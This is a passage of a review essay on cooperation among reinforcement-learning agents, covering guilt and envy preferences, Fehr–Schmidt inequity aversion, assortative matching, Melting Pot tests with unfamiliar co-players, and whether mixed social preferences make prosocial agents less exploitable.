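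A NIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper was puzzled that the Schelling diagram should be a straight line. The line is straight because c and d are constants, so the average falls steadily as cooperators replace defectors. Treating c and d as constants is reasonable over a few steps, before cleaning or overpicking has changed the supply of apples, but not over a whole episode. The formula also ignores differences among cooperators and the difficulty of learning to clean.

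Envy works in the opposite direction. In the appendix, fines and envy lower a cooperator's payoff by β_C(d − c)(1 − x/N) and a defector's by β_D(d − c)(1 − x/N), where β_D is larger because fines fall mainly on defectors. Cooperating is then better when

x/N < 1 − 1/(β_D − β_C)

If the difference between the two weights is 5, an agent does better by cooperating until 80 per cent of the group cooperates. This incentive is strongest when nearly everyone defects, whereas guilt has no effect until many agents already cooperate.

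The envy formula is based on the assumption that some agent is already policing and mostly fines defectors. Hughes and colleagues expect this because keeping away from the policing agent may itself be cooperative in Harvest, and because agents that fine may avoid hitting one another for fear of retaliation. They also think early learning matters, since agents in Harvest start by overpicking, which gives an envious agent something to punish, while several agents in Cleanup clean early on, which gives guilt a starting point.

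### Does needing a uniform group make an agent exploitable?

Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", citing as evidence that cooperation required a homogeneous guilty population. Elsewhere in the paper they state a weaker requirement, that "sufficiently many" agents, or a large proportion, be guilty. They list as a separate limitation that the mix of preferences is "an additional hyperparameter" to set, particularly in games where agents' outcomes are unequal.

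Agents that need a uniform group to cooperate are not necessarily exploitable. Suppose one selfish agent joins four guilty ones in Cleanup and the group's return drops. The drop alone doesn't show whether the newcomer exploited the others. The guilty agents may have kept cleaning while the newcomer ate, in which case it exploited them. Or they may have stopped cleaning and left it with almost nothing to eat, in which case they resisted exploitation but the group's cooperation collapsed.

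To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to record what each type of agent earns, which the first NIPS reviewer asked for in mixed populations. The same reviewer suggested that guilt would make an agent "very exploitable" among co-players the designer doesn't control, but this too was an argument without measurements. Hughes and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would mean freezing a trained guilty policy, training a new selfish agent against it, and comparing both agents' returns with what they would earn under mutual cooperation.

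Guilty agents gave at their own expense in a two-player game called Dictate apples. One agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends those it hasn't eaten to the other. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although pressing could only lower their own game reward. But the recipient began with nothing, which is when guilt should have its greatest effect, so the game doesn't show whether a guilty agent would keep giving to a free rider that was already ahead.

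### One selfish player or one enforcer

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt worked out when a minority determines what a group does. In their public goods game, *n* players each receive some points and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each point contributed gives every player *a* points, where *a* is between 1/*n* and 1, so contributing helps the group, but the contributor loses 1 − *a* points for each point put in.

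A player whose guilt weight is below 1 − a never contributes. If there are k such players and k/(n − 1) exceeds a/2, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Typical experiments have four players and a = 0.5, so one such player is enough to prevent all contributions in equilibrium, because 1/3 is greater than 1/4.

Fehr and Schmidt estimated how common guilt and envy are from ultimatum games, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. On those estimates, only 2.56 per cent of random groups of four would have no selfish member. This roughly matches earlier public goods experiments, in which 73 per cent of 1,042 people contributed nothing in the final round.

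The selfish player ends cooperation because the others are envious as well as guilty. Writing α for envy and β for guilt, as in the utility function, the result can be rearranged to show that a fair player keeps contributing only if the share of *other* players who contribute is above

(1 − a + α)/(α + β)

If contributions return nothing in the short term (a = 0) and the player has no envy (α = 0), the critical share is 1/β, the same value that Hughes and colleagues derived for guilt. The share falls as the return (a) increases and rises as envy (α) increases.

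Suppose four players hold 10 points each and a = 0.5. If all contribute everything, each ends with 20. If one keeps its points, it ends with 25 and the other three end with 15 each. The table shows the choice one of those three faces, assuming the other two continue to contribute.

| Player's preferences | Value of contributing | Value of keeping the points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt of 0.9, no envy | 15 | 14 | Keeps contributing |
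| Guilt of 0.9, envy of 0.9 | 12 | 14 | Stops contributing |

Three players with guilt alone can keep cooperating, which lets the free rider keep its 25 points. Three players with both guilt and envy stop cooperating, and everyone ends with 10. Envy protects players from exploitation by making them stop cooperating when someone free rides, so it also makes the group's cooperation easier to break. Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is always at least as strong as guilt, so their players resemble those in the second row, while an agent trained with guilt alone is closer to those in the first.

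The order of moves also affects how many fair players a group needs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players move at once, one selfish player is enough to make mutual defection the only equilibrium. If the selfish player moves first and the other is guilty enough, the selfish player does best by cooperating, because the second player will copy its move.

Punishment changes the result much more. In a second version of the game, players see what everyone contributed and can pay c points to take one point from somebody else. A player with enough guilt to contribute and enough envy to punish is what Fehr and Schmidt call a "conditionally cooperative enforcer". One such player can sustain full contributions from an otherwise selfish group if

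c < α/((n − 1)(1 + α))

With four players and an envy weight of 1.5, punishers must give up less than 0.2 points for each point they remove. An estimated 61.1 per cent of random groups of four would contain enough enforcers. In the experiment this analysis was meant to explain, about 80 per cent of participants contributed everything when punishment was possible.

The fining beam in Harvest takes 50 points from its target for each point the enforcer loses, so c is 0.02. In a group of five, the formula would require an envy weight of 0.09, far below the 5 that Hughes and colleagues used. If the beam took only four points for each point the enforcer lost, no envy weight would be high enough to make a lone enforcer use it. Harvest is a much more complicated game, but the comparison suggests that one envious agent in five was sufficient partly because the enforcer lost so little by fining. The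 enforcer also loses points for a benefit that everyone shares, which gives other agents a reason to leave the fining to it.

Even with an enforcer, there is an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt expect people to settle on full contribution because it is the obvious efficient and equal outcome. Learning agents that begin with random behaviour have no sense of which outcome is obvious to guide them.

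*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) shows that the number of altruists may not determine whether a group cooperates either. In its main model, a Prisoner's Dilemma with linear altruism, each player knows its own level of altruism but not its partner's. If fear outweighs greed, full cooperation and full defection can both be equilibria under the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how common altruism is. Cooperation can also break down when players doubt those beliefs, even if the beliefs are correct. Guilt creates a similar problem, since it turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

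### Groups with unequal members

Inequity-averse agents treat a difference in earnings as a sign that somebody has behaved unfairly. Fehr and Schmidt predicted that cooperation would be harder to sustain if some players valued the public good more than others, and impossible if the difference was large enough, even with punishment.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Fairness over Equality* with two prisoners, one of whom receives five extra years for a previous conviction. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner serves three. The partner is better off than the betrayer, so a guilt penalty would fall on the victim.

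They tested this in two games. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent earn a point for any coin they collect, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. In their version of Harvest, ten agents collect apples and can zap one another out of the game for 25 steps. The researchers then halved the rewards of half the agents and raised the others' by 50 per cent, changing the penalties in Coins correspondingly. They ran ten trials of each condition.

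In the unequal Harvest, the inequity-averse agents had an envy weight of 3 and a guilt weight of 0.05. The low-paid agents fell behind, incurred large envy penalties and stopped moving, leaving the high-paid agents to collect the remaining apples. The researchers also tried a version of Social Value Orientation that, unlike the linear version, penalises an agent for departing from an equal ratio of rewards. Under that rule, low-paid agents aimed their zaps at high-paid ones, which reduced the gap whether or not the target had overpicked.

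Demir and colleagues propose three changes:

- Each agent's running total is rescaled to show where it lies between that agent's own lowest and highest totals so far.
- Agents receive different social weights, with more weight for those that have more influence. In the unequal Harvest, the multipliers for inequity aversion were 4 for low-paid agents and 6 for high-paid ones.
- Agents pass on estimates of one another's totals when they come within view, so nobody needs constant access to everyone's rewards.

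With all three changes, agents learned to cooperate faster in Coins. In Harvest, the low-paid agents became active again and no longer singled out the high-paid ones. The main comparisons introduced the changes together, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

The researchers also did not add an agent built to defect, and rescaling might make one harder to detect. If an agent earned three times as much as its co-players because it had always free-ridden, its own range would be high. After rescaling, it could look just like an agent that earns more for each apple.

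### Taking the guilt weight from people

Most designers choose a guilt weight by trying several and keeping the one that works best. Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure the weight in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, using data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well, and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah defined guilt as how much further a participant's happiness fell after a partner's bad outcome when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

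Mehta and Shah's estimate of the guilt effect was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39 and a p-value of 0.44, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one many times larger than the estimate. They acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant and treat the estimate as a starting assumption.

They then trained two PPO agents on a similar task, in which the agents took turns choosing for both over 20 rounds. If the chooser gambled and its partner received less than the gamble's average payoff, the chooser lost the guilt weight times the shortfall. Each condition had one training run and 1,000 evaluation episodes.

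| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Combined return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 45.9% | 18.4 |

People made the safe choice 48.4 per cent of the time when choosing for a partner, so the measured weight gave the closest match. A weight of 1 also came fairly close, and with one training run per condition, the difference could be due to chance. The agents with no guilt had the highest combined return, so the agents that best matched human choices did not maximise the group's return.

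This kind of guilt also doesn't protect an agent from a defector the way Fehr–Schmidt guilt did, because the penalty depends only on the partner's shortfall and applies even if the partner is far ahead. The agents observe whose turn it is and the values of the safe payment and the gamble, but have no record of earlier rounds, so an agent trained this way would be as careful with a partner that always gambled on its behalf as with one that always played safe.

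## Why does training among like-minded agents conceal how exploitable they are?

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat agents earn the same scores when they play copies of themselves. A designer therefore can't tell from these scores which policy an unfamiliar agent could exploit. The training algorithm can't distinguish the policies either, because it learns only from the scores.

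### What agents don't learn when everyone cooperates

An agent gets no practice at responding to defection if its co-players always cooperate. Agents that share a cooperative preference do see some defection early in training, when they act almost at random. But a random co-player is just as likely to defect again whatever the agent does, so retaliation brings no lasting benefit. By the time the co-players' behavior settles, it is cooperative. From then on, the agent's training score would be the same whether it responded to defection by retaliating, continuing to cooperate or doing something useless.

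Occasional accidental defections don't solve the problem. Suppose two agents train on their combined reward, and one of them defects by accident in the first of ten rounds. Two unconditional cooperators keep cooperating and earn 59 points between them. Two tit-for-tat agents take turns defecting and earn 50. Training would therefore push the pair away from retaliation, because when every defection is an accident, retaliation only lowers their combined reward.

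Training with more varied partners can supply the missing experience of defectors. That experience could teach an agent with a strong enough guilt penalty to defect back, but an agent that maximises the group's total would have no incentive to change, because it would still score higher by giving.

### Self-play as selective matching

Evolutionary theorists call a similar situation *assortative matching*: individuals meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) worked out which preferences survive under it. In their model, individuals from a large population meet in pairs. Each acts on its own preferences, which its partner cannot see, but its evolutionary success depends only on the payoffs it earns. Nearly everyone has the same preferences (the resident type), and a few mutants have different ones.

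The model's key quantity is the *index of assortativity*, σ. When mutants are very rare, σ is the probability that a resident's partner is a resident minus the probability that a mutant's partner is a resident. Under random matching, both probabilities are close to 1, so σ = 0. If mutants meet only other mutants, σ = 1. For interactions between siblings, σ = 1/2.

Alger and Weibull find that evolution favours individuals who maximise

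(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against a partner who plays y. The second term, π(x, x), is what the individual would earn if its partner also played x. The weight κ is the *degree of morality*. At κ = 0 the individual is selfish. At κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if everyone did the same, and Alger and Weibull call it *homo kantiensis*, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Their main theorem, which needs some technical conditions, is that the stable degree of morality equals σ.

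They illustrate this with a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma that adds 2 to every payoff in the running example, which changes nobody's choices. The stable type always defects when σ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates when σ is at least 2/3. Between those values, it cooperates with a probability that rises with σ and is two-thirds for siblings.

Mutants that defect only occasionally are the hardest to keep out. In the running example, a rare mutant that always defects in a population of full cooperators earns 5 − 4σ on average, which is less than the residents' 3 when σ is above 1/2. At σ = 0.6 it earns 2.6, but a mutant that defects one time in ten earns 3.01 and still spreads.

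Selecting agents by their scores in self-play corresponds to σ = 1, because each candidate meets only itself. The same applies to the guilt and envy weights that Hughes and colleagues tuned in uniform groups, where a setting that did well with itself could be selected however badly it did with others. In a single round, this selection produces homo kantiensis, who cooperates with both cooperators and defectors. Over ten rounds, it could equally well produce tit-for-tat. If such agents then join a population of strangers, σ falls towards 0, where the stable type is selfish.

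The comparison applies only to selection among policies or reward settings, and to agents that share their rewards. A selfish agent that learns by self-play treats its copy's behaviour as fixed at each update, so it can still learn to defect. The theorem is also disputed. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample and a way to repair it, and shows that the theorem fails if mixed equilibria are possible. In that case, any stable preference behaves like ordinary altruism. This makes less difference to exploitability than it might seem, because an altruist who gives enough weight to others also cooperates with defectors in the running example.

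### Evolving a reward instead of choosing one

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, applied this kind of selection to learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest. They kept a population of 50 agents and drew five at a time to play. Each agent learned its policy by reinforcement learning, while an evolutionary process copied the settings of successful agents and mutated them slightly.

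The settings included a small neural network, the *reward network*, which computed an intrinsic reward from the recent rewards of all five players. Evolution could therefore produce intrinsic rewards that worked like guilt, envy or altruism, or ones that didn't help. In the basic version, each agent had its own reward network, and the agent's evolutionary success depended on the game reward it earned for itself.

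The researchers also matched agents by cooperativeness. In Cleanup they ranked agents by how long they had cleaned in the last episode, and in Harvest by how far their return fell below the group's average. Agents of similar rank played together. In a third design, all five players in an episode received the same reward network but kept separate policies. Evolution selected the policies on individual return and the reward networks on the group's total return.

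| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | By cooperativeness | Same as above |
| One per agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Very high returns |
| One shared by the group | Random | As high as with matching by cooperativeness |

A group earns 400 in Harvest if everyone picks as fast as possible, so the agents without reward networks had not learned restraint. With individual reward networks and random matching, the networks tended to become selfish, because an agent that helped others gave up reward while its co-players benefited. Sorting the agents worked only when they had reward networks.

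The shared network succeeded without sorting agents. A selfish reward network could not benefit from generous neighbours, because all five players received the same network and its selfishness lowered the group's return. In Alger and Weibull's terms, reward networks were matched only with copies of themselves, although policies were matched at random. Wang and colleagues conclude that sharing an intrinsic reward function was enough, provided the function was selected for collective return. But they introduced sharing and group selection together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

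In these results, uniformity was a condition for *evolving* cooperative rewards. Wang and colleagues did not test whether cooperation would survive a later loss of uniformity, for example by replacing one member of a trained group with a defector and measuring the damage. There is some reason to expect damage in Cleanup, where the shared reward network evolved into a simple form. The researchers' interpretation is that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which resembles the altruism that leads an agent to work for a free rider. In Harvest, the network evolved two strong weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to keep one another from overpicking.

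### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

The obvious remedy is to test agents with co-players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of such tests. In Melting Pot, the physical game is the *substrate*, the agents under test are the *focal population*, and the unfamiliar co-players are the *background population*. Each test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. Researchers may train agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background population only in the test and cannot learn during it.

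The strangers are bots that Leibo and colleagues trained with special rewards, for example for cleaning or for collecting "defect" tokens. Simple code can then switch a bot between behaviours, and they used this to make one that cleans only if others are cleaning. The main score is the focal agents' average return, excluding the bots' returns. Some scenarios have equal numbers of agents and bots, and the others use one of three modes.

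| Mode | Who plays | Example in seven-player Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Focal agents outnumber the bots | Four focal agents with three bots that never clean |
| Visitor | Bots outnumber the focal agents | Three focal agents with four bots that alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps |
| Universalization | Copies of one focal agent fill every seat | Seven copies of one agent, which do badly if it always cleans or never does |

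Resident mode tests whether a group's cooperation withstands a minority of strangers. Visitor mode often tests whether an agent can fit in with another group's conventions. Universalization fills every seat with copies of one agent, so it measures π(x, x), the payoff that homo kantiensis maximises. It is good at detecting a rigid division of labour. In one chemistry game, agents trained with the OPRE algorithm earned 237.9 each as a trained group, but only 1.5 under universalization. The test cannot detect exploitability, because an unconditional cooperator does well among its own copies.

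Leibo and colleagues also trained agents, which they call *exploiters*, directly on each test scenario to estimate the best achievable score. An exploiter takes a focal agent's place and trains for up to a billion steps to earn as much as it can alongside the bots.

### Agents trained for the group lost more

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms on 21 substrates. Each algorithm had a selfish version, which maximised individual return, and a prosocial version, which maximised the group's average return. The prosocial agents did worse overall in the tests. The table gives results for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best average score. All figures are average returns per focal agent, first in the training group and then with uncooperative bots as some of the players.

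| Game and added bots | Selfish: training → test | Prosocial: training → test |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 defectors among 8 players | 7.3 → 7.0 | 18.6 → 6.2 |
| Cleanup, 3 free riders among 7 | 0 → 0 | 188.6 → 28.4 |
| Open-field Harvest, 2 greedy bots among 16 | 16.3 → 16.2 | 65.7 → 24.5 |
| Open-field Harvest, 6 greedy bots among 16 | 16.3 → 15.9 | 65.7 → 13.4 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, players move around collecting tokens that represent cooperation or defection, and when two players interact, the tokens they hold determine their payoffs. If the six prosocial agents had met all their co-players equally often and earned nothing from the defectors, they would have scored about 13 points, five-sevenths of their training score, but they scored only 6.2. Either the defectors accounted for more than their share of the prosocial agents' encounters, or the prosocial agents also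 did worse with one another, but the average return doesn't show which.

The selfish agents' scores hardly changed, but this robustness has little value because those agents had already used up the apples in Harvest and had never produced any in Cleanup. Even after losing 85 per cent of their return, the prosocial agents in Cleanup did better than the selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues call this game an exception and suggest that successful agents will need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

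They attribute the prosocial agents' losses to learning only cooperative strategies in self-play and so "becoming exploitable by defectors at test time", much as the mechanism above would predict. This fits the games in the table, but other results need a different explanation. In a Stag Hunt, prosocial OPRE agents earned 41.6 in training, compared with 29.5 for selfish ones. When a single agent joined seven bots that mostly hunted stag, the prosocial agent earned 16.4 and the selfish one 34.1. Those bots were cooperators, so exploitation can't account for the difference.

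The prosocial agents may have depended on one another's habits, or they may have been less capable individually. Leibo and colleagues mention that a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, and can produce "lazy" agents that earn reward from their co-players' work.

The scoring also penalizes some generosity. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a lone focal agent joins seven bots that nearly always cooperate, and it must exploit them to score highly. Selfish agents trained with A3C earned 30.9 there and prosocial ones 5.7. Because agents can score poorly either for declining to exploit cooperators or for being exploited by defectors, the average across scenarios measures exploitability less well than the tests with added defectors do.

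Selfish agents had gaps in their training too. In a game called Territory: Rooms, nine players each start in a separate room and can leave one another in peace or break in. Selfish A3C agents earned 236 each when they played together, but a single one placed among aggressive bots earned 27. An exploiter trained in that scenario earned 273, so the skills needed to survive there could be learned. The agents that had settled into dividing the territory peacefully had either never learned those skills or forgotten them. Each algorithm was trained only once on each game, so small differences between these scores may be due to chance.

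Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0*. They warn that without such tests, researchers may mistake agents' growing dependence on one another's behaviour for progress.

### A contest won by recognising one's own side

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that researchers ran in 2023 using Melting Pot. Teams entered agents for four games, including Cleanup and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could practise with 22 public scenarios, but the final ranking depended on 51 others. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best earlier baseline, and several of those eight had used reinforcement learning.

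The winning team wrote its policies by hand. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. If a neighbour didn't perform the same sequence, they treated it as an outsider and tried to take its territory. In Cleanup, they lined up along the western wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to pick apples.

Like the handshake described earlier, these routines let agents recognise one another and cooperate selectively, which restores assortative matching inside a mixed group. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots badly off. In one recorded episode, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then shared the territory. In another, focal agents in Cleanup got a reciprocating bot to start cleaning, then switched to eating apples.

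The organisers wanted agents that cooperate with strangers without being too easy to exploit, but they ranked teams only by the focal agents' returns. They recommend using several measures of welfare, and ranking teams separately in each game so that a team can't win by excelling in only a few.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-examined the contest results to see which social abilities the entries had. The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it placed on entries, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues removed duplicates and demands that were not associated with lower scores, which left seven. For each entry, they used a statistical model to estimate the probability that it had each of the seven abilities, and a "base chance" of success when a demand was absent. The model predicts a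 score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the probability that the entry has the ability if the scenario required it, and the base chance if not.

High-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that didn't call for social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

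The profiles are indirect evidence because the model infers an agent's reciprocity from its scores in scenarios labelled for reciprocity, without checking whether the agent reciprocated. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and the model left out differences between the four games. It also predicted scores poorly for several entries, so Tešić and colleagues compared abilities only among entries for which it explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

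### Fixed test partners and trained adversaries

None of these tests measures how much a co-player trained to exploit a focal agent could take from it, because the bots learned their behaviour before the test and never trained against the agent they would face. Melting Pot's exploiters don't measure this either, despite their name, because they replace the focal agents and learn to do well against the bots. Measuring it would require the direct test described earlier, in which a new co-player trains against the frozen agent.

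Even a simple policy can be exploitable in ways that a fixed set of test partners doesn't reveal. Some Melting Pot bots cooperate until their partner has defected twice, then defect for the rest of the game. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a permanent defector earns 18 points against this policy, 12 fewer than it would earn by cooperating throughout. A tester who used only permanent defectors would conclude that a partner gains nothing by exploiting the policy. But a partner trained against it could learn to cooperate for eight rounds and defect in the last two, earning 34 points and leaving the bot with 24.

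A secret handshake has a similar weakness. It keeps out bots that have never seen it, but an adversary with enough practice could learn to perform the opening sequence and then defect. Alger and Weibull rule out such mimicry by assumption, and fixed bots can't attempt it.

The published results also don't include how much the defectors gained in the tests in the table of prosocial losses, which is part of exploitability. Leibo and colleagues analysed the bots' returns, but not for scenarios in which focal agents were the majority, as they were in all of these tests.

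A trained adversary would give a better estimate of exploitability, but only a minimum, because it might miss a weakness that exists. This happened to Melting Pot's own exploiters in one scenario of King of the Hill, a team game about holding territory. They trained directly against the opposing bots and still scored −991, no better than agents acting at random. V-MPO agents that had never met those bots scored 628, because self-play had given them opponents that improved at their own pace.

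## Does mixing social preferences make a population's cooperation more robust?

Giving agents different social preferences is a natural remedy if training among like-minded agents leaves them unprepared for others. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) compared uniform and mixed populations in Cleanup and a variant of Harvest. Typical agents earned more in the mixed populations, but the experiment did not establish whether the mixture was the reason or whether it would help against a defector.

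### A target for sharing rewards

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five for each 1,000-step episode, so each agent kept meeting new combinations of co-players. Their Harvest variant, HarvestPatch, has apples in separate patches, and whoever eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch.

The agents had a Social Value Orientation, but it worked differently from the linear version described earlier. Each agent tracked its *reward angle*:

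reward angle = arctan(others' mean reward / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as its average co-player, and 90° if it earns nothing while others earn something. The agent's SVO is the angle it aims for, and its utility is

own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

where w sets the penalty for missing the target.

This rule treats defectors differently than a linear rule does. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give an angle of 45°, defecting on a cooperator gives 0°, and cooperating with a defector gives 90°. The table shows the resulting utilities if an agent loses an illustrative 0.1 points per degree.

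| Target | Cooperator: value of cooperating / defecting | Defector: value of cooperating / defecting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.5 / 2 | −6 / −0.5 | Always defects |
| 60° | 1.5 / −1 | −3 / −0.5 | Cooperates only with the cooperator |
| 90° | −1.5 / −4 | 0 / −3.5 | Always cooperates |

In this game, any target between 32.5° and 72.5° produces conditional cooperation, which no linear SVO angle can do. Above 72.5°, the agent cooperates even with a defector, because receiving nothing brings it close to its target. A population with targets on both sides of 72.5° would therefore contain both conditional and unconditional cooperators.

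### Three settings instead of one

Hughes and colleagues described the mix of preferences as an additional hyperparameter, and Wei and colleagues said the same of their own agents. In this design, the mix has at least three settings.

The first is the mean target angle, which determines how generous the population is overall, and the second is the standard deviation, which determines how much its members differ. McKee and colleagues drew each population's 30 targets from a normal distribution, using five means from 15° to 75° and four standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. With four populations per combination, there were 80 mixed populations per game. They compared these with 12 uniform populations per game, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°.

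The third setting, *w*, controls how much an agent's target matters relative to apples. When *w* is zero, every agent is selfish whatever its target. Raising *w* gives the target more weight, which can also change how an agent treats defectors. In the example above, an agent with a 75° target cooperates with a defector if *w* is 0.1 but defects if *w* is 0.05.

McKee and colleagues chose w by testing several values on uniform populations of 20 altruists (agents with a 90° target) and keeping the value with the highest collective return. They then used the results, 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, for all populations. This favoured the uniform altruists, so it can't explain why a mixed population beat them in Cleanup. But a different w might have suited populations with lower targets better. The formula also makes agents with a 0° target slightly spiteful rather than simply selfish,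 since any reward for the others moves the angle away from zero.

### Higher returns or fairer ones

The table gives average collective returns and equality scores after training. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
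| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists collected a third more than the best mixed populations, but a few agents got most of it. In Cleanup, the 75° mix earned over three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared it far more equally.

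A population's total return can be high even if one agent earns nothing, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 across all mixed populations and 15.8 across all uniform ones (p < 0.001). In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2 (p = 0.020).

### Why most altruists worked for a few

The uniform altruists developed an odd form of the *lazy agent* problem, in which agents rely on a shared reward. Most agents did the group's work that earned no game reward, which satisfied their preference for others to earn more. A smaller number collected the apples, against their preference.

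The target angle helps explain this split. Suppose five agents with a 90° target have ten apples. If each takes two, every agent is at 45° and misses its target by 45°, for a total of 225°. If one takes all ten, it misses by 90° and the other four are exactly on target, so the total is 90°. An altruist in the equal group also has a reason to move towards the unequal split, because it can remove its whole penalty by giving up its two apples.

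McKee and colleagues describe such agents as doing the same prosocial work even when the group's composition changes radically. Such an agent would presumably keep working for a defector too, so lazy agents may be exploitable as well as unequal, although the experiment did not test this.

Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-player Cleanup with a different formula. More altruism led to more cleaning, but when the agents gave almost no weight to their own reward, equality fell sharply and one agent did most of the work. Specialising also wasted effort. Pairs that maximised the sum of rewards spent almost as much time cleaning as pairs whose preferences combined altruism and fairness, but earned 42 per cent less.

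Agents can also learn to spread the work without mixed preferences. Mohamed and colleagues found that their most productive agents also shared rewards very unequally. They gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, which reduced the value an agent placed on its own gains if it had been ahead. In Escape Room, where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave, the agents then shared the lever-pulling instead of leaving it to the same ones every time.

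### The mixture or the average?

The median comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. Both kinds of population had an overall average target of 45°, but the uniform ones were at 0°, 45° and 90°, while the mixed ones had means from 15° to 75°. In Cleanup, every population with a mean of 45° or less earned almost nothing. The mixed populations' advantage came from those with means of 60° and 75°, and there were no uniform populations at those targets to compare them with.

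Mixed and homogeneous populations can be compared directly only at 45°. At that angle, the mixed populations earned 98 more points in HarvestPatch, but the difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. Both kinds of population failed in Cleanup.

A lower target might have reduced the lazy-agent problem without any mixing. If five agents all have a target of 75°, they miss it by a total of 150° when they split the rewards equally, and by only slightly less, 135°, when a single agent collects everything. If the target is 60°, the equal split is much better, with a total miss of 75° compared with 180° for a single collector. A uniform 75° population might therefore have shared its rewards more equally than the 90° one did.

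McKee and colleagues tested the effect of spread among the mixed populations. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with slightly higher median returns when the mean was also high (interaction p = 0.030). The corresponding test in Cleanup found no significant effect (p = 0.30), although the best mixed populations had done well there. The range of spreads was narrow, so a larger difference might have had a clearer effect.

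The narrow range also limited what agents could learn about defectors. Even in the most varied population with a mean of 75°, a target of 0° would be almost seven standard deviations below it, and fewer than one agent in 200 would have a target below 45°. Agents in these populations met co-players with different degrees of generosity, but practically no selfish ones after the early stages of training.

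Even though the population as a whole was fairly equal, agents with higher targets tended to earn less relative to their co-players. McKee and colleagues examined one successful 75° population in each game over 100 episodes. For each extra degree of target, an agent's actual reward angle was about 1.5° higher in HarvestPatch and 2.1° higher in Cleanup. Agents with higher targets were also less likely to eat the last apple in a patch, stayed farther from others while harvesting, cleaned more, and left the orchard to clean while apples were still in view.

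The results are evidence of fairer rewards and less rigid specialisation, but they provide little evidence about exploitability because no outside defector joined any of these populations. The direct test described earlier would have to compare uniform and mixed populations with the same mean social preference.

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, came closer to testing agents with strangers. They first estimated how often two agents from the same population would choose different actions in the same situation. Behaviour varied significantly more in populations with mixed SVOs than in populations without SVO, while uniform SVO made no significant difference.

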